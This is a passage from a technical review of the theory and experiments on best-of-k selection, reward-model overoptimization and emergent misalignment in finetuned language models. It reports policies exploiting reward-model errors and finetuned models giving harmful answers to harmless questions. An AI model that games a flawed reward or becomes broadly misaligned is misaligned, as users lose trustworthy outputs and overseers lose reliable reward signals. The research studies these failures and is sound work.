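The first term is the benefit already described. The second is the cost of overshooting, and it grows with the distance to the judge's target. With two samples, selection gets half of the maximum benefit at no second-order cost. Further samples add to both, but the benefit levels off sooner. If t is below 3·C2/C1, the error is lowest near

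k = (4/3)/(1 − t·C1/(3·C2)).

The best k is about 3 when t is half of that limit and about 13 when t is 90% of it. Above the limit, more samples always help. A worse judge usually has a larger C2/C1, so there is a finite best k over a wider range of temperatures.

Under best-of-k, a simple calculation shows the same pattern. With the judge's target at 14, four standard deviations above the mean answer, selection nearly always returns the largest of the k answers. The standard formulas for the largest of k bell-curve draws then give these errors:

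| k | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 1.03 | 2.46 | 9 |

The largest of five answers averages 11.2, close to the truth. With more samples, the largest answer keeps rising toward the judge's target, and at 100 samples selection does worse than returning the first answer. Five samples also beat unlimited samples at the best temperature (error 0.73), because the largest of five varies less between attempts.

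Even a fairly good judge can have a finite best k. In Halder and Pehlevan's formula for large k, the best-of-k error approaches its limit from below when (μR − μT)·(μR − m) exceeds s²/2, so some finite k gives a lower error than unlimited sampling. In the example, this happens for any judge whose target is above about 11.37, although unlimited sampling still beats a single answer for targets up to 12.41.

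Best-of-k selection with a realistic k also moves answers less far toward the judge's target of 14 than training on the same judge could. The student gives an answer above 13.5 only about once in 4,300 draws, so best-of-k needs thousands of samples to get near the target. By comparison, the tilted distribution at β = 0.1 has a mean of 13.8 and an error of 7.9.

### The best judge exaggerates

At T = 40, the judge with a target of 14 had a lower error than the judge with the true teacher's target of 11, because softmax selection moves the mean answer only part of the way to the judge's target. The target therefore has to lie beyond the truth for the mean answer to reach the truth.

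With unlimited samples, the best target is

μT + t·(μT − m).

At T = 4 in the example, t is 2 and the best target is 13. This target gives an error of 0.67, compared with 1.11 for the true teacher. For finite k, Halder and Pehlevan multiply t by k/(k − 2), which is 1.04 for k = 50. The prior makes the student's mean answers too small, so their best judge has a weight vector that points in the same direction as the teacher's but is longer. In their simulations, the best amount of exaggeration grew in proportion to T, as the formula predicts.

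As T approaches zero, t does too, and the true teacher becomes the best judge for large k. The benefit of exaggeration also depends on knowing which way the student is wrong, and a developer who knew that could correct the student directly instead.

### A perfect judge and the 1/k² law

With the true teacher as judge, best-of-k returns whichever of the k answers is closest to the truth. Let p be the height of the student's bell curve at the truth. The chance that none of the k answers falls within a small distance r of the truth is about exp(−2kpr), so the closest one is typically at a distance of order 1/k. The average squared distance is 1/(2k²p²), or

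(π·s²/k²)·exp(ΔT²/s²).

This is Halder and Pehlevan's result for large k. In the example the error is about 8.5/k², so doubling the number of samples cuts it to a quarter.

The exponential factor increases the error when the model is confidently wrong. If s were 0.5 instead of 1, with the mean answer still at 10, the error would be about 43/k², five times as large. Reward training reduces the variety of answers, so it can make later selection less effective, even with a perfect judge.

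Halder and Pehlevan also ask whether to spend extra compute on more samples or on more training data. When the judge is perfect, selection is best-of-k and training data is already plentiful, more samples are clearly the better use of compute. This is because the student's answers include label-like noise of variance σ², which the judge can filter out but more training data can't remove. The advantage shrinks as σ grows, and they interpret a larger σ as a harder task. At high temperatures, where selection is weak, more data can be the better choice.

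### Tests on language models

Halder and Pehlevan tested the predictions on GSM8K, which contains grade-school maths word problems, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Each prompt contained eight worked examples. The models wrote out their reasoning and a final answer at a low sampling temperature of 0.2, and a judge scored each response from 0 to 10. The error measure depended on the probability that softmax selection would return a correct response.

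One judge, Mistral-7B-Instruct, is a general-purpose language model that gave each response a single score, using either a short prompt or a detailed one. The other, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is a process reward model trained to check mathematical reasoning, and it scored every step. The prompt could change Mistral's score a lot. For example, one response stated that 9 × 2 = 20 but still gave the right final answer, 18. Mistral scored it 0 with the short prompt and 5 with the detailed one.

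With Mistral as the judge, Llama's error was lowest at intermediate values of k and the selection temperature, as the theory predicts for an imperfect judge. The detailed prompt lowered the best temperature but left the best k roughly unchanged. In the solvable model, the best temperature was also lower for better judges, and the best k hardly changed over a range of judges.

These optima are hard to locate precisely because Mistral improved Llama's accuracy by only about one percentage point in total, and the comparison of prompts used a single set of Llama's responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) independently found that best-of-k accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell as k grew. Subtracting an estimate of the judge's uncertainty from each score removed the decline.

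The process reward model raised Llama's accuracy from 77% to 87%, and the error fell almost steadily as k increased. This fits the prediction that more samples help when the judge is good, but the error fell at a rate very different from 1/k². In their conference slides, Halder and Pehlevan report fitting error curves proportional to a power of 1/k.

| System | Fitted power | Reduction in error from doubling k |
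|---|---|---|
| Solvable model, perfect judge | 2 | 75% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.187 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.063 | 4% |

At these rates, halving the error would take about 40 times as many samples for Llama and about 60,000 times as many for DeepSeek.

A generalized version of the theory allows the error to fall more slowly. If the density of answers near the truth is proportional to the distance from it raised to a power b, the error falls as (1/k)^(2/(b + 1)). A bell curve has b = 0. The fitted powers correspond to b of about 10 for Llama and 31 for DeepSeek, which would mean that the models almost never gave answers close to the truth. That seems implausible for Llama, which was right 77% of the time without any selection.

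A simpler explanation is that questions differ in difficulty. If a model answers a question correctly with probability q, even a perfect judge choosing from k samples fails with probability (1 − q)^k. This falls exponentially for any one question as k grows, but the average over many questions falls slowly if q is close to zero for some of them. If q were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average would be 1/(k + 1), and a larger share of nearly impossible questions would make it fall more slowly. The process reward model's mistakes would flatten the curve further.

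The agreement is therefore qualitative, and Halder and Pehlevan also describe it that way in their slides for the best k and the best temperature. They did not estimate ΔT, ΔR or s for a language model, so the theory gave no numerical prediction of either value for Llama.

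## How hard can a model be optimized against a reward learned from limited data?

The imperfect judge in the last section had a fixed error. In practice, developers usually train a reward model on human comparisons of answers, and its errors depend on how many comparisons there are and what they cover.

In the simplest case, the proxy reward is the sum of the true reward and an independent error, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The proxy then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The tilted optimum with a KL divergence of K raises a normally distributed reward by √(2K) times its standard deviation, so at 8 nats the proxy rises by 4·√2 = 5.66. The true reward contributes half of the proxy's variance and therefore half of this increase, so it rises by 2.83, compared with 4 for a perfect proxy.

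Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the general rule that the true reward's share of the gain in proxy reward equals its share of the proxy's variance. They call the shortfall regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Here the share stays constant, so under harder optimization the true reward rises by less than the proxy but never falls.

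Correlation between the error and the true reward doesn't produce a peak either, if the two are jointly Gaussian. If their covariance is c, the true reward changes by (1 + c)/β, so it falls from the start if c is below −1 and otherwise never falls. Some errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is too high by the same amount for every output, which leaves the ranking unchanged. An imperfect proxy is therefore not enough to produce a peak.

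### Rare but enormous errors

Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward except on one in 10,000 outputs, chosen at random, where it is 10 too high. The true reward again has a standard deviation of 1. A developer keeps only the outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold.

| Threshold | KL divergence (nats) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 2.36 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 3.06 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 1.02 |
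| 5 | 9.2 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 13.0 | 2.37 |

At a threshold of 5, outputs with a glitch far outnumber excellent ones, and the outputs with a glitch are no better than average. At 12, a glitch alone is no longer enough to pass, so selection favours good outputs again.

With heavy-tailed error, this recovery never happens, because there is always a larger error that isn't rare enough to offset its size. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the average of a proxy with such error can be made arbitrarily high with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

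The proof works by moving a small probability, c/t, onto outputs that score above t. This raises the average score by about c or more and gives a KL divergence from the original model of roughly (c/t)·log(1/P) nats, where P is the original probability of scoring above t. Suppose P is 1/t³ and c is 10. Moving 1% of the probability to scores above 1,000 gives a divergence of 0.15 nats, and moving 0.01% to scores above 100,000 gives 0.0024. If P were e^(−t) instead, the divergence would stay near 10 nats however large t was.

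If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy that has barely moved from the reference policy can't have a much higher true reward. Its proxy reward can still be very high, and Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They don't claim that training would necessarily find such a policy. They think reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow under an ordinary KL penalty. The problem can't occur if the proxy reward is bounded or light-tailed.

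They also prove a version for selection with a threshold, as in the table. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward returns to its starting value as the threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this kind of result a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimizing is useless, and distinguish it from a strong one, where over-optimizing is harmful.

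If the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

Kwa and colleagues therefore examined the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores on text from a Llama chat model were close to a bell curve, as were the smaller model's scores on random tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were too. An automated search for strings that Starling scores too highly found nothing dangerous. A policy that gave the best such string 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original policy.

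This is reasonable but inconclusive evidence against heavy tails in those two models. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, and a light-tailed proxy makes light-tailed error likely but doesn't guarantee it.

### Errors that depend on the output

Independence between the error and the true reward is the less plausible assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward, yet optimization fails. The true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise.

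A very high proxy score then almost always belongs to a mediocre output with a large positive error. A threshold of 1 gives an average true reward of 0.74, but a threshold of 3 gives only 0.34. Kwa and colleagues state that the average approaches 0 as the threshold rises. The limit is 1, because the better of these mediocre outputs need a slightly smaller error to reach the threshold, but the average true reward still stops growing.

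*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) describes a more extreme case, where large errors occur mainly when the true goal is low. Optimization then drives the true goal to zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. This is the reverse of the usual expectation that lighter tails are safer, so measuring the tail of a reward model's error isn't enough. We also need to know which outputs have the large errors.

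### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

These theorems take the error as given. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much true reward any method could gain from a given amount of data.

In their model, each possible response has an independent true reward from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p, so p measures how much the suitable responses to different prompts overlap. The data are M comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. The base policy also ignores the rewards, so it earns μ on average. For any policy with a KL divergence of at most K from the base policy, the gain over μ is at most

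σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The proof has two halves, one for each term in the minimum. The half for K uses a standard inequality: for any t > 0, t times the gain is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(t·(reward − μ)) under the base policy. For a bell curve that logarithm is t²σ²/2, so

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ·√(2K).

The half for M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and any other response has an expected reward of μ whatever the labels are. A policy can therefore do no better than choose the best admissible response among those compared, or accept an expected reward of μ. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are admissible. The largest of N draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ·√(2·log N) above the mean. The extra 1 inside the logarithm accounts for the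 option of accepting μ.

For p = 0.01, the formula gives these ceilings:

| Comparisons M | KL divergence at which data become the limit | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.3 nats | 3.26σ |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 nats | 4.45σ |

A hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by 37%, and each tenfold increase justifies only about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues recommend setting the KL budget close to log(pM), because a smaller budget misses possible gains and a larger one risks over-optimizing.

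The ceiling is the same with noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues show that it has the right form by constructing a dataset that ranks √(2M) responses by comparing every pair. For large M and K, the gain from this dataset is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling, but the gap is wider at realistic sizes. With a million comparisons and p = 0.01, the dataset ranks 1,414 responses, of which about 14 are admissible for a given prompt, and the best of 14 averages 1.7σ above the mean. The formula is therefore more useful for predicting how gains grow with data than for predicting their size.

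The experiments treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true rewards. Proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from that model's comparisons of responses by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. M ranged from 600 to 300,000, with 300 comparisons per training prompt. For each proxy, the researchers measured the true reward of best-of-k on 128 new prompts, for k up to 8,192, and recorded the peak.

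For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in the peaks. A line in log M explained 99.0%, one in √M 80.3%, and one in M 57.1%. The peaks also grew slowly when the tilted distribution replaced best-of-k, and when label noise changed a third of the labels.

The evidence for logarithmic growth is strong, but it is weaker for the square root. Over this range √(log M) is almost linear in log M, and with noisy labels log M fitted the smallest proxy's results slightly better. With exact labels, √(log M) was the better fit for the two larger proxies.

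The fit also doesn't confirm the mechanism. Each response appeared in only one comparison, and the test prompts were new. If rewards were independent across responses, the comparisons would have carried no information about the test responses, and no gain would have been possible. The gains came from the proxies' ability to judge unfamiliar text, which the theory summarizes as p. The true rewards also weren't Gaussian. In the four prompts the researchers examined, their distributions tended to have a longer lower tail.

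### Why real curves fall below the ceiling

The theory predicts that the true reward levels off once the data run out, whereas Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that it falls. The two results are compatible because the formula gives an upper limit on the true reward, and only a well-chosen proxy comes close to that limit.

In Aouad and colleagues' construction, the proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons. A response that no comparison covers gets the average score, so optimization never pushes the model toward it. A trained reward model lacks this safeguard and may give such a response any score.

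Suppose that 99% of the reference policy's outputs are ordinary, with a true reward from a standard bell curve that the proxy measures exactly. The other 1% are strange outputs that the data don't cover. They all have a true reward of −1, but the proxy adds an error with a standard deviation of 3. The tilted optimum then behaves as follows:

| β | Share of strange outputs | Proxy reward | True reward |
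|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 17% | 2.18 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 6.65 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 17.0 | −1.00 |

The true reward rises to a peak and then falls below its starting point, even though there are no heavy tails. If the proxy gave every strange output its expected score of −1, the true reward at β = 0.5 would be 2.0.

Gao and colleagues give a similar explanation for their own curves, that the reward model's scores become less reliable as optimization moves outputs away from its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Kwa and colleagues also think dependent errors are the most likely explanation, because the tails they measured were light, but they can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails.

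The 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges, and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from its comparisons. With d = √KL, these formulas fitted the true reward:

- best-of-k: d·(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy, and larger proxies had a smaller b and so a slower decline. The best-of-k formula was chosen using values of k up to 1,000 and correctly predicted the result for k up to 60,000. Under this formula, the whole gain disappears at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks. For reinforcement learning, the factor is about 7.4.

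A KL penalty did not improve the true reward at a given KL divergence. It only made training stop earlier on the same curve of true reward against KL divergence, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings. Policy size also mattered little, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at nearly the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found that more data raised the true reward, but they found no simple formula for the increase. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't. The square-root-logarithm rule has no such threshold, and Aouad and colleagues fitted it from 600 comparisons upward. Aouad and colleagues' proxies started from much more capable pretrained models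 than Gao and colleagues' did, and these may already have had most of the features needed to judge an answer.

### The exact frontier between reward and KL divergence

The rule that reward grows with √KL is exact only for special reward distributions. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* derives the largest possible gain in the optimized reward without assuming any distribution. In the tilted distribution p, the reward of each answer is β·log(p/π_ref) plus a constant. Averaging this under p, and subtracting its average under the reference policy, gives

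gain = β·(KL(p ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ p)).

In the opening example, β is 0.354 and each divergence is 8 nats, so the gain is 0.354·(8 + 8) = 5.66, as before. For bell-curve rewards, the paper's formula agrees with the √KL rule, although the paper presents it as a refutation of that rule.

The same gain equals the covariance, under the reference policy, between the reward and exp(reward/β) divided by its average. A developer can therefore estimate the frontier from the base model's answers before training. About a thousand answers per prompt were usually enough, but a small β requires more because a few high-scoring answers then dominate the average.

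Best-of-k was on or near this frontier at every KL divergence, for k up to 10,000, in experiments on safe answers from a 7-billion-parameter model and summaries from a 1-billion-parameter one. PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, were well below the frontier even after an extensive search for good settings.

A calculation for normally distributed rewards also puts best-of-k close to the largest gain possible for its KL divergence. That divergence is log k − (k − 1)/k, and the gain is the average of the largest of k draws.

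| k | KL divergence (nats) | Gain from best-of-k | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 |

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for continuous rewards, best-of-k can match a tilted optimum perfectly if and only if an answer's shortfall from the maximum reward follows an exponential distribution. If the average shortfall is s, the match occurs at β = s/(k − 1).

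Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) show in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that best-of-k with k = exp(KL budget) becomes equivalent to the optimum as outputs get longer, assuming that the model draws every token independently and the reward adds up over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this to tokens that depend on a limited stretch of preceding text. But a budget of 0.1 nats per token over 1,000 tokens would require e^100 samples, so the theorem doesn't make best-of-k a practical substitute for training on long outputs.

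The frontier describes the reward being optimized, which in practice is the proxy. A method close to the frontier needs little KL divergence to gain proxy reward, and may also need little to over-optimize. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used more KL divergence than best-of-k, both to reach its peak true reward and to decline from it. The two methods looked much more alike at equal proxy reward, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. PPO's distance from the frontier therefore doesn't show that it produces worse answers.

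*Theoretical Limits* also calculates how much the proxy's errors reduce the true reward. The reduction can grow quickly as β falls, because an error changes an answer's weight exponentially, just as a real difference in reward does.

Averaging several reward models reduces this loss of true reward. If their errors are independent and average to zero, the loss shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of models. In the opening example, averaging four proxies would raise the gain in true reward from 2.83 to 3.58. Averaging wouldn't remove an error that all four learned from the same data.

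Even when the reward has no errors, the number of training prompts limits the trained policy's performance. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, assume that the true reward is known on n training prompts and depends linearly on fixed features. If the prompts cover the feature space increasingly well as n grows, the trained policy's shortfall from the optimum shrinks roughly as 1/√n. This is compatible with the much slower growth that Aouad and colleagues found, because the shortfall is the distance to a fixed target, while their result concerns the ceiling on how extreme a reward the data can support.

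### Retraining the reward model on new outputs

When developers repeat preference training in rounds, they can retrain the reward model on each round's new comparisons. These comparisons cover the kinds of outputs the policy now produces, where the old reward model is least reliable.

The ceiling formula suggests why this could be valuable. It depends on p and M only through their product, so making comparisons a hundred times as relevant has the same effect on the ceiling as collecting a hundred times as many. The formula applies here only by analogy, because the theorem requires the pairs to be chosen without knowledge of the rewards. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive data collection to future work.

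Gao and colleagues made a prediction from their formula for reinforcement learning. If r rounds each cover a distance d/r, and the coefficients stay the same, the final true reward is

r·(d/r)·(a − b·log(d/r)) = d·(a − b·log d + b·log r).

Retraining therefore adds b·d·log r. Four rounds add 1.39·b·d, and another four add only 0.69·b·d. The loss from independent noise, which lowers a, remains.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, 2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a policy with 410 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true preferences, comparing responses to 1,000 instructions in each round. Over-optimization decreased from round to round but hadn't disappeared after four, and for most methods the gains became small after three. This is consistent with a logarithm, though four rounds are too few to establish one.

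Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Restarting each round from the original finetuned model was robust but limited how far optimization could go. Continuing from the latest policy was risky because later rounds often failed to undo early over-optimization.

Retraining the reward model can even make its errors worse. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) points out that the policy's outputs determine what the next reward model learns. Standard algorithms ignore this influence by treating the current reward model as fixed. The policy can then exploit an error in the reward model and produce training data that reinforce it, which the paper calls alignment collapse.

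Their remedy adds a correction to the reward that penalizes outputs the reward model currently overrates, especially those whose scores are sensitive to the model's weights. Measuring the overrating directly requires the true preferences. A less demanding version estimates it from how the score changed in the latest update, since a falling score suggests that the previous one was too high.

In a test with a known true reward and a small neural network as the reward model, the standard method approached the best answer and then drifted away, while the corrected method converged. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward. More data can't fix this, just as it can't correct a judge whose direction is wrong. The reward model in this test kept only its 50 most recent examples, whereas Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping all of them.

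The evidence from language models is more limited. Gauthier and colleagues finetuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 steps, training only the last layer of the reward model, and had another model compare answers to 817 questions. The correction based on true preferences beat standard training by 440 to 256, with 121 ties. The version a developer could use in practice won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties.

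## Do finetuned language models show the predicted behaviour?

Researchers had a particular theory in mind when they designed many of the language-model experiments described so far, including those on judges and reward scaling. Other researchers finetuned language models to document or fix a safety problem. Their results test the toy models more independently but less precisely, because these researchers seldom recorded the overlaps and noise levels that the formulas require.

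### Does misalignment set in at a phase transition?

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied candidate for a sudden change. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced it with a rank-one LoRA update and supplied five datasets that cause it, including insecure code and bad medical, financial and sports advice. They reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour. This is some of the main evidence that the change is sudden, and Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate it in *An Emergent Mirage*.

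A rank-one update consists of two vectors, which makes its path easy to follow. Rao and colleagues looked for turns by computing the cosine between two displacements from a vector's position at a given training step, one to its position five steps earlier and one to its position five steps later. The cosine is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line and +1 if it doubles back, so a sudden peak indicates a turn. In the solvable LoRA model with a plateau, the update's size and its overlap with the right direction grow together, so a turn and a change in behaviour should come at about the same time.

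Rao and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. They trained rank-one and rank-32 updates in three phases, using either risky, safe, then risky answers or safe, risky, then safe answers. At regular checkpoints they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each. An answer counted as misaligned if GPT-4o-mini scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

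The model did become broadly misaligned. In the first risky phase, the rank-one vectors also turned sharply near step 200, but the turn didn't match the rise in misaligned answers. In later phases the cosine had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. This counts against the solvable model's prediction that a single turn brings the new behaviour, though less strongly than it seems to, because the misalignment curve the paper cites for this comparison comes from the rank-32 update.

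Another of their early results looked like hysteresis, where a system's history determines its state. Forty safe examples were enough to undo most of the misalignment, and more training on risky answers then did not bring it back. This would have been interesting because, near a discontinuous transition, a student's history can decide which of two solutions it ends up in. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the realigned model could become misaligned again.

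In these runs, the finetuned model gave harmful answers to harmless questions but was not much more willing to answer harmful questions. The fourth-power law describes damage to behaviour such as refusal, so it may not apply to this kind of misalignment.

Rao and colleagues used one model size, so they couldn't have told a phase transition from a crossover even if the turn had matched the behaviour. Varying the rank of the update doesn't help, because it changes what finetuning can learn but leaves the model the same size. Any sharp change seen in a single model has the same limitation, including the one Turner and colleagues reported.

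Counting the answers that score below a cutoff can also make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose alignment scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the average falls steadily during training. The share of answers below 30 rises only from zero to 2% as the average falls from 90 to 50, then reaches 50% as the average falls to 30.

Arnold and Lörch (2025) broke down the change in a model's behaviour during harmful finetuning, using order parameters written in plain English, such as how aligned an answer is. According to the summary in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), alignment made up only about 3% of the total change and degraded last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked.

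This is unlike a solvable model, where a few order parameters determine everything the student does. If alignment is 3% of the change, a jump in the overall output distribution could be almost entirely a change of style. Plain-English order parameters also don't come from equations for the training process, so they may not settle to fixed values in large models. The decomposition shows what changed and in which order, but identifying a phase transition would require repeating it at several model sizes to see whether the alignment part of the change gets sharper as the models get larger.

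### Larger models and late onset

Schreiber and Goldstein covered the widest range of model sizes. They finetuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and finetuned a second version of each model on secure code. The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences, three times each, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10. They measured emergent misalignment as the difference in average score between the two versions, which excludes any damage that finetuning on code would cause even if the code were secure.

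Only two of the open models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, were significantly misaligned in both runs. Across all 13 models, the size of the effect had a correlation of 0.67 with the number of parameters. This doesn't show that the change was more sudden in larger models, because the researchers had only about eight checkpoints per run, too few to measure how quickly it happened. The models also came from four families and had different learning rates, so size wasn't the only difference between them.

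For each run that ended in misalignment, the table gives the last checkpoint at which the difference was not yet statistically significant. Training lasted about 40 steps.

| Model | Run | Last safe step | Share of coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 1 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 2 | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671B) | 2 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 24 | 96.6% |
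| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 28 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 2 | 32 | 100% |

In the high-dimensional limit, two typical runs of the same model should give nearly the same result, a property called self-averaging. Misalignment appeared twice as late in one run of Qwen3-235B as in the other. The final effect for the Llama model was 0.99 points in one run and 2.06 in the other. Some of this variation is measurement noise, but it suggests that self-averaging is a poor approximation for misalignment, even in models of this size.

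On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task by the last safe checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment comes from training for too long and that stopping early mostly avoids it. Part of the delay before misalignment appears is just the time it takes for a small effect to become statistically detectable.

The three-weight network can't produce this kind of delay, because its output on the untrained input changes from the first step and stops changing once the network fits the training example. The fourth-power law does predict slow early damage, but a simpler explanation is that a language model's training loss keeps falling after its answers look right, since raising the probability of the training answers still lowers the loss. The weights that different prompts share can therefore keep changing after the task score has levelled off.

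For example, suppose training steadily raises the log-odds of insecure code from −2, and raises the log-odds of a misaligned answer half as fast, from −7. When the model writes insecure code 93% of the time, only 0.9% of its answers to other questions are misaligned. When it writes insecure code 99.97% of the time, 12% of those answers are misaligned. Someone watching the two scores would see the model finish learning the task and then become misaligned, but this would be a crossover, with a single smooth process driving both scores.

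The delay was much shorter when Schreiber and Goldstein finetuned 12 models on reckless medical advice. All of them became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. The test sentences were partly about harm and safety, so they had more in common with bad medical advice than with insecure code. This fits the idea that behaviour on new inputs changes faster when their representations overlap more with those of the training data.

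Zhang and colleagues also found mostly gradual change, chiefly in 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. In most cases, misalignment grew linearly as the logarithm of the training loss fell. The log-odds example would produce roughly this pattern, because the loss on a nearly certain answer shrinks exponentially as its log-odds rise. The match is only suggestive, since the loss on real text never gets close to zero. A smooth curve is also evidence for a crossover but not proof of one, and their models didn't cover enough sizes to check for sharpening.

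They ran something close to a test for coexisting solutions. They finetuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with five learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised the learning rate to try to reach a different minimum. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and better alignment than the other. With 24 test questions, the largest gap in alignment was about 17 points out of 100. With 200 or more questions, it was only about 4 points, so most of the apparent difference was noise.

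So none of the schedules found a solution that fitted the data equally well and stayed aligned. This agrees with Soligo et al., whose narrow solution had a higher loss. It also makes it less likely that finetuning on such data involves two competing minima, as in the attention model that switches from position to meaning. Competing minima are still possible, because every run started from the same weights, and in the attention model the starting point decides which minimum training finds.

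All of these studies looked for a change over training time, but even the solvable models often show only a crossover as training proceeds. The composition of the data may be a better quantity to vary. Wang et al. found that the degree of misalignment depends on the fraction of incorrect answers in the finetuning data. A linear student trained on a mixture of two teachers learns a weighted average of them, so its behaviour would change smoothly with that fraction. Measuring misalignment at different fractions in several sizes of one model family would directly test whether language models also change smoothly.

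### Which prompts does misalignment reach?

The overlap account also predicts where misalignment should spread. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined each of three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with each of four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They finetuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful answers from one combination at a time and tested them on all 12.

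Misalignment spread more to prompts that shared the training data's task than to prompts that shared its topic. For instance, a model trained on bad tutoring in one subject also tutored badly in the others. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both can involve telling the user directly what to do.

To control similarity exactly, they also trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on artificial sequences. Every task had two valid answers, and the researchers arbitrarily labelled one misaligned. They first trained the model to give the aligned answer everywhere, then to give the misaligned answer for one combination of topic and task. The change spread more to similar topics and tasks, and task similarity mattered more than topic similarity.

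These results fit the overlap account if the overlap is in how the model computes its answer rather than in the words of the prompt. Misalignment also spread more widely across topics for tasks that the artificial model had learned well. A model that has mastered a task probably uses the same features for it whatever the topic. Similarly, in the three-weight network, the output for an untrained input changes more when that input has a stronger connection to the shared readout.

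Finetuning on good answers from almost any combination brought misalignment close to zero, whichever combination had caused it. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory well, because a single shared weight would make damage and repair equally broad. The scoring could explain part of the difference. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 out of 100, so a repair that raised every answer to 35 would look complete.

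### Variety in random numbers

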